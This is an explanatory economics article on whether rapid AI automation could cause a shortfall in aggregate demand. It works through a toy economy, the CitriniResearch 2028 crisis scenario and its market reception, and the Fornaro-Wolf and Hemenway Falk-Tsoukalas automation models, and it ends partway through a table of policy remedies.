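# Could Rapid AI Automation Cause a Shortage of Demand? Income Distribution, Fixed Contracts and Financial Stress Tests

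## What is a demand shortfall amid abundant output?

A demand shortfall occurs when total spending on an economy's output (aggregate demand) is less than what the economy could produce with its workers and capital fully employed (potential output). Aggregate demand consists of household consumption, business investment, government purchases and net exports. When it drops below potential output, firms cut production and jobs even though nothing has damaged their ability to produce, and workers and capital stand idle.

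Rapid automation by AI could open a gap between what the economy can produce and what people buy. If AI lets firms produce more with fewer paid workers, potential output rises while the people who used to buy the output lose the income they bought it with. Firms do not keep making things that nobody buys, so the abundance would be in productive capacity, and the shortfall would appear mainly as unemployment and idle equipment rather than unsold goods. Economists and investors disagree about whether this could happen on a large scale. They disagree mostly about who would get the money that firms stop paying in wages, and what the recipients would do with it.

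### From layoffs to defaults

A demand shortfall could begin when a company finds that AI can do some of its employees' tasks for less money, and lays people off, cuts their pay or stops hiring. Economists call this loss of work or pay "displacement." The creation of new tasks for people, called "reinstatement," has offset much of the displacement from past automation. If displacement outpaces reinstatement, the labor share falls, which is the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners.

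A dollar that a firm saves on payroll stays in the economy as profit or lower prices. Demand falls short only if owners spend less of that dollar than the workers did. A household's marginal propensity to consume, or MPC, is the share of an extra dollar of income that it spends. People who live on a salary usually have a higher MPC than rich shareholders, so moving income from workers to shareholders lowers consumption unless the shareholders' spending habits change.

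A single firm has little reason to consider how its layoffs affect total demand. If it lays off a hundred people, it keeps all the wages it saves, while those workers cut their spending mostly at other firms. Those firms' lost sales are a demand externality, a cost of the layoffs that the firm making them does not bear.

Debt makes the fall in demand worse. A fixed nominal contract requires payments of a set amount of money, even if the payer's income or the price level changes. The standard example is a fixed-rate mortgage. A household whose income halves can halve its restaurant spending but not its mortgage payment, so it first cuts what it buys from other businesses. Once its savings run out, the lender takes the loss. Companies with falling sales have the same problem with their loans. Many of them owe the money to private credit, meaning investment funds and similar lenders that have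 taken the place of banks and public bond markets. Lenders with losses lend less, which reduces spending further. Falling prices would make a displaced worker's groceries cheaper but would not lower the mortgage payment, which would become larger relative to other prices.

### A small economy in numbers

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of all income and spend every bit of it. Owners receive the other 40 percent and spend 30 percent of what they get. Firms invest 28, whatever happens to their sales, and there is no government or foreign trade. Out of each 100 of income, workers then spend 60 and owners 12, which leaves 28 unspent. Since one person's spending is another's income, total income *Y* has to equal consumption plus investment:

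*Y* = 0.72*Y* + 28, so *Y* = 28 / 0.28 = 100.

Suppose potential output is also 100, and AI lowers the labor share to 50 percent. Out of each 100 of income, workers spend 50 and owners spend 15, so the unspent part rises to 35. If investment stays at 28, income settles at 28 / 0.35 = 80.

Spending falls in rounds. First, 10 of income shifts from workers to owners. Workers cut their spending by 10 and owners add only 3, so total spending drops by 7. The people who lose those 7 in sales cut their own spending by 65 percent of the loss, or 4.55, and the people who lose those sales cut theirs by about 2.96. Over all rounds, the drop adds up to 7 / 0.35 = 20.

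If firms invest 35 instead of 28, income is 35 / 0.35 = 100 again, with the labor share still at 50 percent.

| Case | Labor share | Investment | Total income | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 28 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Labor share falls | 50% | 28 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Labor share falls, investment rises | 50% | 35 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Investment bust, labor share unchanged | 60% | 22.4 | 80 | 48 | 32 |

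In the second row, owners end up with half of 80, which is the same 40 they had before. Each firm cut its wage bill to raise its profit, but total profit did not change, and workers lost 20. With investment fixed, owners as a group cannot save more than firms invest, so when they try to save more, sales fall and their total saving stays the same.

This result depends mostly on fixing investment at 28, and nothing in the real world holds it there. The gap in first-round spending is only 7, and many things could fill it. Owners could spend 44 percent of their income instead of 30. A government could borrow and buy 7 more of output, or it could tax owners by 10 and give the money to workers. Prices, which the example ignores, could fall, so that each wage buys more. People who fear a slump and people who dismiss it can therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what would offset the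 lost wages, by how much and how soon.

The most familiar offset is a lower interest rate. When households spend less of their income, a central bank can cut its rate so that firms find more projects worth borrowing for. The natural interest rate is the real interest rate (the rate after allowing for inflation) at which demand equals potential output. In the example, it is the rate at which firms choose to invest 35. That rate may be very low, and a central bank cannot usefully cut its own rate below a lower bound near zero. If firms want to invest only 31 at that bound, income settles at about 89.

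Growth in capacity makes the shortfall harder to close. Suppose the same AI raises potential output to 120. If output returns only to 100, a shortfall of 20 remains. Full use of capacity requires investment of 42, compared with 33.6 at the old labor share.

### How it differs from an AI investment bust

A demand shortfall caused by displacement differs from an AI investment bust, which is a better-known worry. Companies have borrowed and spent heavily on data centers. If the profits do not come, they will stop building, their share prices will collapse, and owners will lose along with workers. This would also reduce aggregate demand, and the last row of the table shows the same total income of 80. The causes are nearly opposite, because in a bust AI earns less than its backers expected, while in a displacement shortfall it works as well as its builders hoped, or better. *Abundant Intelligence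 and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), which models the displacement shortfall mathematically, also distinguishes it from the fear that people will lose control of AI systems.

Evidence that AI can do more paid work should lower concern about an AI investment bust but, if anything, raise concern about displacement. Data center construction is a form of investment, so while it continues, it offsets part of any demand lost through lower wages. A bust after several years of displacement would remove that support.

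### The old dispute over general gluts

Economists have long disagreed about whether production can outrun demand in a whole economy. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, held that production itself creates demand, because people pay for goods with the value of what they have made. One trade may glut its market, but only when it has made too much or others too little. Thomas Malthus, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), called this doctrine "utterly unfounded". He argued that landlords and capitalists who save add to the supply of goods while buying less themselves, and that the workers they hire do not make up the difference. He quoted David Ricardo's answer that a man with £100,000 a year who received £10,000 more would not lock it in a chest but would spend it, invest it or lend it, all of which is demand. Malthus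 doubted that displaced workers would find an adequate share of the product if Britain could make all its goods with a third of the labor and had no wider foreign market. He also saw real danger if cheap goods led people to save more instead of spending more, but in actual conditions he found "little reason to apprehend any permanent evil". The Swiss economist Sismondi, in a passage that *Functional socialism* reproduces, blamed "the unjust distribution of the goods produced" rather than the better machine. In a passage that Rosa Luxemburg quotes, he compared the economy to a fair where booksellers swap stock, but the books remain unsold until someone turns up who wants them and will pay. Ricardo changed his mind about machines, though not about demand, in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, where he judged the workers' fear of machinery "not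 founded on prejudice and error". In his example, a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages sets half the men to build a machine, and ends with the same £2,000 profit but only £5,500 left to pay workers. The harm comes from a smaller fund for hiring, not a shortage of buyers, and Ricardo expected new savings to rebuild the fund. Applied to the example above, Say and Ricardo assumed that the extra saving would become investment of 35, while Malthus denied that anything guaranteed it.

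### The Citrini scenario

The modern version reached a wide public on February 22, 2026. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), published under the general title *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is written as a market memo dated June 30, 2028. CitriniResearch is an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023; Alap Shah, of the firm LOTUS, contributed the idea. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 high. CitriniResearch called the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". Everything in it after February 2026 is invented, including the headlines attributed to Bloomberg and Reuters.

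In the story, coding tools improve so much in late 2025 that corporate customers can threaten to build their own software, and one of them gets a 30 percent discount on renewal. Software companies also charge per user, so a client that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licenses. They respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI. By 2027, AI agents also shop for people and compare prices without tiring, so profit margins collapse at delivery apps, travel sites, insurers and card companies.

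In this scenario, laid-off professionals take whatever work they can find. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber at $45,000, and the influx of people like her lowers pay for existing drivers. High earners live on their savings for two or three quarters, which delays the effect on economic statistics, but a recession arrives by the second quarter of 2027. Private credit loans to software companies start to default that summer. The largest is a $5 billion loan to the customer-service company Zendesk, whose lenders had counted on recurring subscription revenue. Losses spread to life insurers that had invested policyholders' savings in such loans, and markets crash in November. By June 2028, borrowers with excellent credit records are falling behind on mortgages in San Francisco and Seattle, and investors have begun to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market. Unlike the mortgages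 of 2008, these loans were "good on day one". The government mostly taxes wages, so its receipts fall 12 percent below official projections just as it needs to pay out more.

The scenario is a vivid and mostly coherent chain of cause and effect. CitriniResearch chose the figures to fit the plot, so it is not a stress test in the usual sense, which calculates what a severe but conceivable scenario would do to incomes, borrowers and lenders. CitriniResearch describes the layoffs as a loop with "no natural brake", which relies on two assumptions that it mostly states rather than defends.

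One claim is that reinstatement, the creation of new work for people displaced by automation, fails. Those who make this claim grant that the best counterargument has held for two centuries. Cash machines, for instance, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. They reply that AI is general enough to do the new jobs too. They may be right, but that depends on how far and how fast the technology advances, which demand accounting cannot settle.

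In the memo, a typical company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the $30 million saved on wages goes to AI suppliers and becomes revenue for chipmakers, builders and power companies. The other half is profit. The memo keeps data-center construction at $150–200 billion a quarter throughout the slump, but never compares the demand this creates with the lost wages. In its scenario, the labor share falls from 56 percent to 46 percent. With the spending habits of the small economy above and investment unchanged, this would cut total income by between 18 and 19 percent. Raising investment by about 23 percent would fully offset that loss.

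The memo's best-known phrase, "Ghost GDP", obscures this gap. It refers to output "that shows up in the national accounts but never circulates" through the rest of the economy. But in the national accounts, every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income and of somebody's spending, counting firms' purchases and additions to their inventories. Output therefore cannot stay in the accounts for long without buyers. If owners save the income they receive and no new investment absorbs the saving, measured output falls. CitriniResearch's own chronology follows this pattern, with GDP booming in 2026 and shrinking for two quarters by the middle of 2027. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, made the related point that profits get spent or reinvested, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which appeared four days after the memo.

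### How markets took it

On Monday, February 23, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones 1.7 percent. Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles* linked part of the fall to the memo. DoorDash and American Express, both of which CitriniResearch had named among its casualties, lost more than 6.5 percent each, and a fund of software companies lost 4.8 percent. The overlap between the companies named in the memo and those that fell is the best evidence that traders were acting on it. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* went further and attributed a sharp fall in technology shares to the memo.

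There were other causes that day. IBM's 13 percent drop, its worst since October 2000, came as the AI company Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernize COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines. President Trump had also announced a 15 percent tariff over the weekend. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, written for the Associated Press, attributed the day's losses to the tariffs and to continued selling of companies likely to lose out to AI, and did not mention CitriniResearch. Besides this fear of AI's success, he reported the opposite fear, that Alphabet and Amazon might never earn back what they were spending on chips.

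The selling began before the memo appeared. Ten days earlier, on February 12, the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent as investors sold shares in companies that AI might undercut, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. Early that month the AI executive Matt Shumer had warned office workers about their jobs in an essay that drew 85 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026); ForkLog put the CitriniResearch memo at 24.4 million. A few days after the fall that followed the memo, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that, perhaps for the first time, a piece of self-published fiction had helped to push the market down. The memo seems to have been one cause among several. Over February as a whole, seven of the index's eleven sectors rose, according to S&P Global (2026).

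A fall in DoorDash's share price is also weak evidence about aggregate demand. In the memo, rival delivery apps pass 90 to 95 percent of the fee to the driver. DoorDash's shareholders lose heavily, but drivers earn more and spend most of it. Much of what frightened traders that Monday was a similar transfer from companies that profit from their customers' inertia to the people who deal with them, which would tend to raise consumption.

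## Can automation lower total spending?

The small economy in the previous section shrank because its firms kept investing 28 whatever happened. Real firms would probably invest more once machines could do more of the work, and that investment might make up for the spending lost with those wages. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a 2026 paper by Luca Fornaro of CREI in Barcelona and Martin Wolf of the University of St. Gallen, presents a model in which firms choose how much to invest, and output can still fall. The model is small enough to work through by hand, so readers can see which assumptions produce the slump.

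### Tasks, workers and capitalists

Production in the model consists of many tasks, say a hundred. People can do all of them, but capital, which includes AI, can do only a share *J*. Advances in AI raise *J*. Capital is cheaper than labor for every task it can do, so firms automate all of those tasks.

The model combines tasks using the standard Cobb-Douglas form, under which firms spend the same amount of money on each task. When a task gets cheaper, firms buy proportionally more of it, so their spending on it stays the same. The capital share of income therefore equals *J*, the share of tasks done by capital, and the labor share equals 1 − *J*. If capital does 40 percent of the tasks, its owners receive 40 percent of all income and workers receive 60 percent. This simplifying assumption affects the split. If firms needed the tasks in fixed proportions, the automated ones would take a shrinking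 share of spending as they got cheaper, and money would move toward the tasks that people still do.

In the model, workers own nothing, cannot borrow, and spend their wages as they earn them. Capitalists, the richest tenth of households, own all the capital. They value wealth for its own sake as well as consumption, and the richer they get, the more weight they put on wealth. With Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, capitalists whose wealth grows by 10 percent raise their consumption by less than 2 percent. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) traces the idea that people save differently out of wages and profits to Nicholas Kaldor in 1955 and Luigi Pasinetti in 1962.

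When people are out of work, money wages fall gradually over years rather than all at once. Employment can therefore stay below the number of people who want jobs, and the central bank can change the real interest rate by changing its own rate. The model has no foreign trade, and everyone in it foresees the future correctly after the initial surprise.

### Why output falls

Output has to equal the spending on it. If *C* is capitalists' consumption and *I* is investment, then

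*Y* = (1 − *J*)*Y* + *C* + *I*, so *JY* = *C* + *I*.

Workers spend exactly what they receive, so their income and spending cancel out in the second equation. Capitalists' income, *JY*, must therefore equal capitalists' consumption plus investment.

Now suppose that the central bank holds the real interest rate at *r*. Firms add capital until it earns just enough to cover interest and wear, so the capital stock is *K* = *JY* / (*r* + *δ*), where *δ* is the fraction that wears out each year. Replacing the worn-out part takes investment of *δK*. Capitalists' wealth consists of this same capital, and their consumption depends only on their wealth and on *r*. So both *C* and *I* depend on *J* and *Y* only through the product *JY*. Writing *X* for that product gives

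*X* = *C*(*X*) + *δX* / (*r* + *δ*).

Since consumption rises so slowly with wealth, only one positive value of *X* satisfies this equation. *J* does not appear in it separately, so an advance in automation leaves *X* where it was. If *J* goes up, output must come down in proportion:

*Y*(new) / *Y*(old) = *J*(old) / *J*(new).

The interest rate determines how much wealth capitalists want to hold. At an unchanged rate, firms would not invest all the extra saving that a larger capital income would bring, so sales fall until capital income returns to its original level, as in the small economy.

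Investment doesn't fill the gap because automation affects it in two opposite ways. Firms need more machines per unit of output, since machines now do more tasks, but they also expect weaker sales, which reduces the number of machines they need. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. Fornaro and Wolf also solve an extreme version in which the capital stock is fixed, and output falls by the same amount.

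In the model, falling wages don't restore employment while the real interest rate stays fixed. Prices fall in proportion to money wages, so labor gets no cheaper relative to what it produces.

### The calibration

Fornaro and Wolf start with *J* at 0.40, roughly the capital share in the United States, and raise it to 0.43, closing half the remaining gap each year. If the real rate stays fixed, output falls to 0.40/0.43, or about 93 percent, of its old level. Workers' income falls by about 12 percent because they get 57 percent of the smaller total instead of 60 percent of the larger one. Capitalists' income is unchanged because 43 percent of the new output equals 40 percent of the old.

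They compare this with an economy in which the central bank keeps everyone employed. The table shows the long-run position in each case, with old output set at 100. The figures for investment, employment and the full-employment return come from solving the model's equations with their parameters.

| | Before | After, real rate fixed | After, full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share, *J* | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
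| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Capitalists' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 36 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

The rise to 110 is an assumption. Fornaro and Wolf set the productivity of capital so that automation would raise potential output by 10 percent in the long run. Their figure falls between that of Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 1 percent over a decade, and those of much more optimistic economists. They call the calibration "highly speculative".

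Almost all of the 10 percent depends on new capital. With the old capital stock, the same automation would raise potential output by only about 0.6 percent. Workers therefore lose at first even under full employment, because their share of income falls right away, while the machines that make up for it take years to build. Eventually workers are between 4 and 5 percent better off. Unemployment accounts for less than half of the gap between 93 and 110. The rest is output the economy can no longer produce because nobody built the capital for it. Fornaro and Wolf warn that anyone who looked only at unemployment would underestimate the loss.

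The workers' loss in the slump comes entirely from a fall in employment of about 13 percent. Real pay rises slightly for those who keep their jobs.

The demand externality can also hurt the firms that automate. Fornaro and Wolf describe a "paradox of productivity", in which a firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but its sales can drop because other firms have automated too. This happens only if automation saves less than 7 percent of the cost of a task. In their calibration it saves about 23 percent, so the automating firms sell roughly a fifth more units than before, while firms that did not change their methods sell at least 7 percent less. The full paradox therefore applies to automation that is barely worth doing, of the kind that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have called "so-so technologies". In either case, firms as a group gain nothing, since total capital income stays at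 40.

### How small the gap is

In the calibration, a small gap in spending sets off a large slump. If output stayed at 100 after *J* rose to 0.43, workers would spend 3 less. Firms would invest about 2.2 more to equip the newly automated tasks, and capitalists would consume about 0.1 more. Total spending would fall short of output by roughly 0.7.

That 0.7 grows into 7 because nothing in the model counteracts it when the interest rate is fixed. Spending falls in rounds, as in the small economy, but here each round also lowers investment. By the same logic, an extra 0.7 of spending that did not depend on sales would keep output at 100, though it would not deliver the promised 10 percent gain. An economy this sensitive would also respond strongly to small influences that the model leaves out, so the model is poor evidence about the size of a slump, though it is good evidence that one is possible.

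### Would richer workers change the result?

Some workers have savings, and many own shares through their pensions. If workers spent 90 cents of each dollar of wages instead of all of it, and other spending did not respond, output would fall by 5.5 percent instead of 7. Savings also let people keep spending for a while after they lose a job. These effects weaken and delay the slump but do not eliminate it.

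Share ownership would not prevent the slump unless it spread as automation advanced. Suppose that workers owned a fixed fraction of the capital and spent the income from it. That spending would also depend only on *JY*, so *JY* would again stay constant and output would fall by the same 7 percent. Workers would lose less, because part of their income would stay constant.

### Do the rich save what they gain?

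The model depends on capitalists saving part of any additional income. In surveys of American households, the rich save a larger share of their income. *Sufi Masterclass*, a set of lecture slides by Sufi, reproduces 2004 estimates by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes that households between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income saved 17 percent of it, while the top 1 percent saved 51 percent. Age could explain some of this, since people in mid-career both earn and save the most. *What explains the decline in r∗?* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) therefore compares households born in the same years, and finds that the top tenth still saved between 10 and 20 percentage points more of their income than everyone else. The gap seems to have widened. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (Ma, Song and Toda, 2025) cites a later estimate by Mian, Straub and Sufi that the top 1 percent raised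 its saving rate from about 43 to over 54 percent of disposable income since the 1980s.

Research from Norway casts some doubt on what these rates mean. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues found in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* that saving rates there were about the same at most levels of wealth once they left out capital gains. Wealthy Norwegians got richer mainly because they held on to assets that rose in price. *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* finds that capital gains make up over 80 percent of saving by the wealthiest tenth in American survey data.

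The distinction matters for demand because someone whose house doubles in value, but who lives as before, has not reduced total spending. If the rich saved only through such gains, and spent their dividends as freely as workers spend wages, moving income from wages to profits would do little harm to demand. But some capital gains come from profits that a company kept instead of paying out, and no household has spent that income. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) counts such business saving, subtracts pure changes in asset prices, and still finds a large rise in saving at the top. *Do the rich really save more*, a Boston Fed study, sorts Americans by lifetime earnings. It finds that, without capital gains, wealth relative to lifetime earnings is flat over most of the distribution and higher in the top tenth. That is a narrower finding than "the rich save more", but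 the top tenth is the group that owns the capital in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

How much shareholders spend out of a rise in wealth is less certain. Fornaro and Wolf assume one cent a year for each extra dollar. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) arrives at 1.6 cents for a dollar of capitalized AI profits, but offers this as an input for testing a model, not as an empirical estimate. The economics newsletter econjared cites an estimate of 2.8 cents for stock market wealth in general. The choice among these figures doesn't affect the size of the slump at a fixed interest rate, because the ratio *J*(old)/*J*(new) doesn't depend on capitalists' preferences. If capitalists spend more of their extra wealth, the first gap is smaller, but each later round of losses fades more slowly, and the two effects cancel. But the less capitalists spend out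 of extra wealth, the further the interest rate must fall to prevent a slump.

### Where the saving of the rich went

The United States has already had a long shift of income toward people who save, without AI. Mian, Straub and Sufi found that annual saving by the top 1 percent was higher after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s, by about 3 percentage points of national income. They also compared states to link this to inequality, and found that the rise in top income shares was important in generating the extra saving.

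Net domestic investment did not rise, though it should have boomed if saving turned into investment automatically, as Say and Ricardo supposed. Instead, the bottom 90 percent of households borrowed the money or ran down their own saving, followed after 2008 mainly by the federal government. Mian, Straub and Sufi traced financial assets through banks, funds and companies to their final owners and found that almost two-thirds of the increase in the top 1 percent's accumulation of financial assets consisted of claims on household and government debt. In a version revised in February 2026, which uses tax records from 1963 to 2019, Mian and colleagues again conclude that the rich financed much of the rise in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and in federal debt afterward.

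This history supports one half of the slump argument, that extra saving at the top can go on for decades without producing more capital. But total spending mostly kept up, which counts against the other half. The rise in saving was several times larger than the 0.7 that sets off the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's calibration, yet for 25 years households with less money borrowed enough to fill the gap. Atif Mian calls this "indebted demand" in *Extreme inequality is fueling a global debt crisis* (2026), written for the IMF's magazine. Such borrowing pays for consumption, so it creates no new income to repay the debt, and it stopped in 2008 when households could take on no more debt. People who expect AI to take their jobs would be unlikely to start it again.

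In a rival account, some of the saving was a response to government borrowing. According to *Fiscal Policy and the Saving Glut of the Rich*, the American government paid for redistribution through inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and through debt backed by future taxes from the early 1980s. Top earners in a progressive tax system expect to pay most of those taxes, so they save by accumulating government bonds. On this view, that saving would not have depressed spending if the government had borrowed less. The comparison between states gives some support to Mian, Straub and Sufi, since federal borrowing was common to all states, but it does not show how much of the national total came from each cause.

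### Foreign customers and faster growth

A country can also sell abroad what its own people do not buy, as China did in the 2000s. By Mian's account, China's current account surplus, roughly the excess of a country's income over its spending, approached 10 percent of GDP just before the 2008 crisis. Foreigners borrowed to pay for these goods, and when they could borrow no more, China turned to debt at home. Leaving out trade is therefore a serious omission if AI displaces workers in one country. It matters little if AI displaces workers in all the large economies at about the same time, because the world as a whole has no foreign customers.

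Fornaro and Wolf also treat AI as a single advance in automation, after which growth returns to normal. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is pessimistic. If AI speeds up scientific discovery, firms will invest more because they expect larger markets, and capitalists will consume more because they expect larger incomes. This extra spending could prevent the fall, because the first gap is small. Investment about 2 percent higher than the model's firms would choose at the old level of output would be enough, if it lasted. But faster progress in AI might also raise *J* further and sooner, which would widen the gap, and the model can't be used to compare the two effects.

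### The fixed interest rate

The slump depends most of all on the central bank holding the real interest rate fixed. In the full-employment column of the table, the real return on capital ends up at 4.7 percent instead of 5.5. That fall of less than one percentage point is enough for the economy to grow by 10 percent instead of shrinking by 7, because cheaper funds lead firms to build the additional capital and capitalists to hold it.

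Expectations cause part of the slump. While firms are building that capital, the rate consistent with full employment is above 5.5 percent for a time before falling. The interest rate in the slump economy is therefore not unusually high in the first years, but firms expect poor sales because they know the central bank will not cut it when the investment boom ends.

A separate model shows how much the result depends on this premise. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026), by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, has nearly the same two groups: workers who spend their whole wage and capitalists who value wealth for its own sake. AI again moves income toward the capitalists, but here the interest rate can adjust and everyone who wants to work does so. The additional saving, which causes a slump in the other model, then lowers the long-run interest rate and supports a much larger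 capital stock. Workers end up with higher wages, though with a smaller share of income.

Caballero's economy reaches that abundance only if investors are too optimistic for a time and build more than they otherwise would. If they value capital correctly from the start, the economy stays where it is, with little AI. If they become disillusioned before they have built enough, it slides back. A flexible interest rate removes the shortage of demand in this model, but it does not guarantee abundance.

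Bank of Canada economists Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion about policy in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, using a model with two sectors and wages that resist falling. In their model, automation causes unemployment in the short run unless the central bank provides support.

Fornaro and Wolf use the fixed rate as a benchmark to show what automation would do if policy did not respond. They say they are "not predicting that AI will necessarily lead to a slump", or even that a slump is the most likely outcome. They expect the result to depend on monetary and fiscal policy, and think monetary policy might not be enough on its own, partly because interest rates have a lower bound.

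Data on the natural interest rate are consistent with Fornaro and Wolf's mechanism but don't prove it. Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed show in *The R∗–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that the American labor share and the natural rate have fallen together. The labor share was between 60 and 65 percent from 1970 to 2000 and has been about 55 percent in recent years. The natural rate was between 2.5 and 4 percent in the earlier period and has recently been about 1 percent. In their estimates, a natural rate one point lower goes with a labor share about 2.5 points lower. The 3-point fall in the labor share in Fornaro and Wolf's calibration would therefore go with a fall of a little over one point in the natural rate, close to the 0.8 points in their model. But Cho and Williams warn that a common cause, such as slower growth or longer lives, could have lowered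 both, and that faster trend growth might raise both again.

With a natural rate of about 1 percent, a central bank has much less room to cut interest rates than it had in 1990. After 2008, the Federal Reserve lowered its rate to zero and spending still fell short. In Mian's account, government deficits made up the difference.

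## Would firms that foresee the damage hold back?

In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, firms automate to raise their profits but gain nothing as a group. They might hold back if they foresaw this. CitriniResearch claimed that its spiral of layoffs had no natural brake, and in *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) asked why firms' foresight would not stop it. In their model, every firm knows exactly how much spending its layoffs destroy, yet each one still automates more than is good for the firms as a group.

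### One firm's choice

The model describes an industry of *N* identical firms. A worker does each task for a wage *w*, and AI can do it for *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each firm chooses the fraction *α* of its tasks to automate. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so the firm also pays an integration cost, which is *kα* for the next task and *kα*²/2 in total.

Displaced workers recover a fraction *η* of their old wage from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's goods, so each automated task costs the industry

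*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in sales. Owners spend nothing in the industry, and outside buyers spend a fixed amount. Firms make the same quantity of goods whether people or AI do the work. The price adjusts until everything sells, and the firms divide the revenue equally.

Per task, automation therefore changes a firm's profit by

*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − *kα*²/2,

where *ᾱ* is the average automation rate in the industry. When one firm automates another task, it keeps the whole saving *s*, but it bears only its own share of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*. It keeps automating until the integration cost of the next task uses up the difference, which gives the private rate:

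*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If all the firms moved together, each would lose the full *ℓ*. The rate that maximizes their joint profit, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the cooperative rate, is therefore lower:

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two rates is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. Its cause is the demand externality.

The private rate doesn't depend on what rivals do, because their layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount whatever it chooses. That makes the private rate a dominant strategy in game theory, which is why foreseeing the damage doesn't stop firms from automating. A firm can't recover the sales it loses to rivals' layoffs by holding back, and if it expects rivals to hold back, it can still profit by automating.

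### Seven firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with *w* = 1, *c* = 0.30, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.30, *k* = 1 and *N* = 7. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.70 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35. The firm itself loses 0.05 of those sales, and its six rivals together lose the other 0.30. Firms automate 65 percent of their tasks, although automating 35 percent would maximize their joint profit.

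The table shows how much a firm's profit changes, compared with no automation anywhere, if it and its rivals choose either of these rates.

| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.029 |
| Firm automates 65% | +0.106 | +0.016 |

A firm earns 0.045 more by choosing 65 percent, whatever its rivals do. When all firms choose it, each gains 0.016, about a quarter of the 0.061 that was available.

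Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set outside spending at 10. If each firm has one unit of tasks, its total profit is 0.929 without AI, 0.990 at the cooperative rate of automation and 0.945 at the private rate. Workers' income per firm is 1 without AI, 0.755 at the cooperative rate and 0.545 at the private rate. Compared with the cooperative rate, over-automation therefore costs owners about 4.5 percent of their profit and workers 28 percent of their income.

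As a test, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small firms. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. But this search would find nothing wrong in their own example, because profits there are still higher than before AI arrived. Falling profits would not be conclusive either, because once every firm has a cost saving, competition often forces them to pass it on to customers.

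More competitors widen the gap because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales losses it causes. A monopolist bears the whole loss and automates 35 percent. Two firms would each automate 52.5 percent, and with a very large number of firms, each would automate close to 70 percent. Competition here makes firms ignore more of the harm they do to one another, although it usually also pushes them toward what their customers want.

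### When the trap is worst for owners

If integration costs nothing (*k* = 0), each firm automates either everything or nothing, and it automates everything if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*. If *s* is also less than *ℓ*, every firm earns less profit than it did before AI. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do worse when everyone defects than when no one does. For example, if AI costs 0.80 per task instead of 0.30, each firm saves 0.20 but loses 0.05 through its own layoffs and 0.30 through its rivals' layoffs, which leaves it 0.15 worse off.

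With the other parameters unchanged, the dilemma arises only if AI is cheaper than people but costs more than 65 percent of the wage. At the original cost of 0.30, firms with no integration costs would automate everything, and each would gain 0.35. Full automation would also maximize their joint profit, so they would have no reason to restrain one another, even though workers would lose 70 percent of their income. In this example, the gap between the automation firms choose and the level that maximizes joint profit disappears once the integration-cost parameter *k* falls to 0.35.

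Over-automation therefore hurts owners most when AI is easy to install but barely cheaper than people. If AI becomes both cheap and easy to use, as people who fear mass displacement expect, the model describes a conflict between owners and workers rather than harm to both.

### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge six policies by whether each closes the gap between the private and cooperative rates. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

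| Policy | Private rate | Cooperative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises *η* from 0.30 to 0.60 | 67% | 50% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
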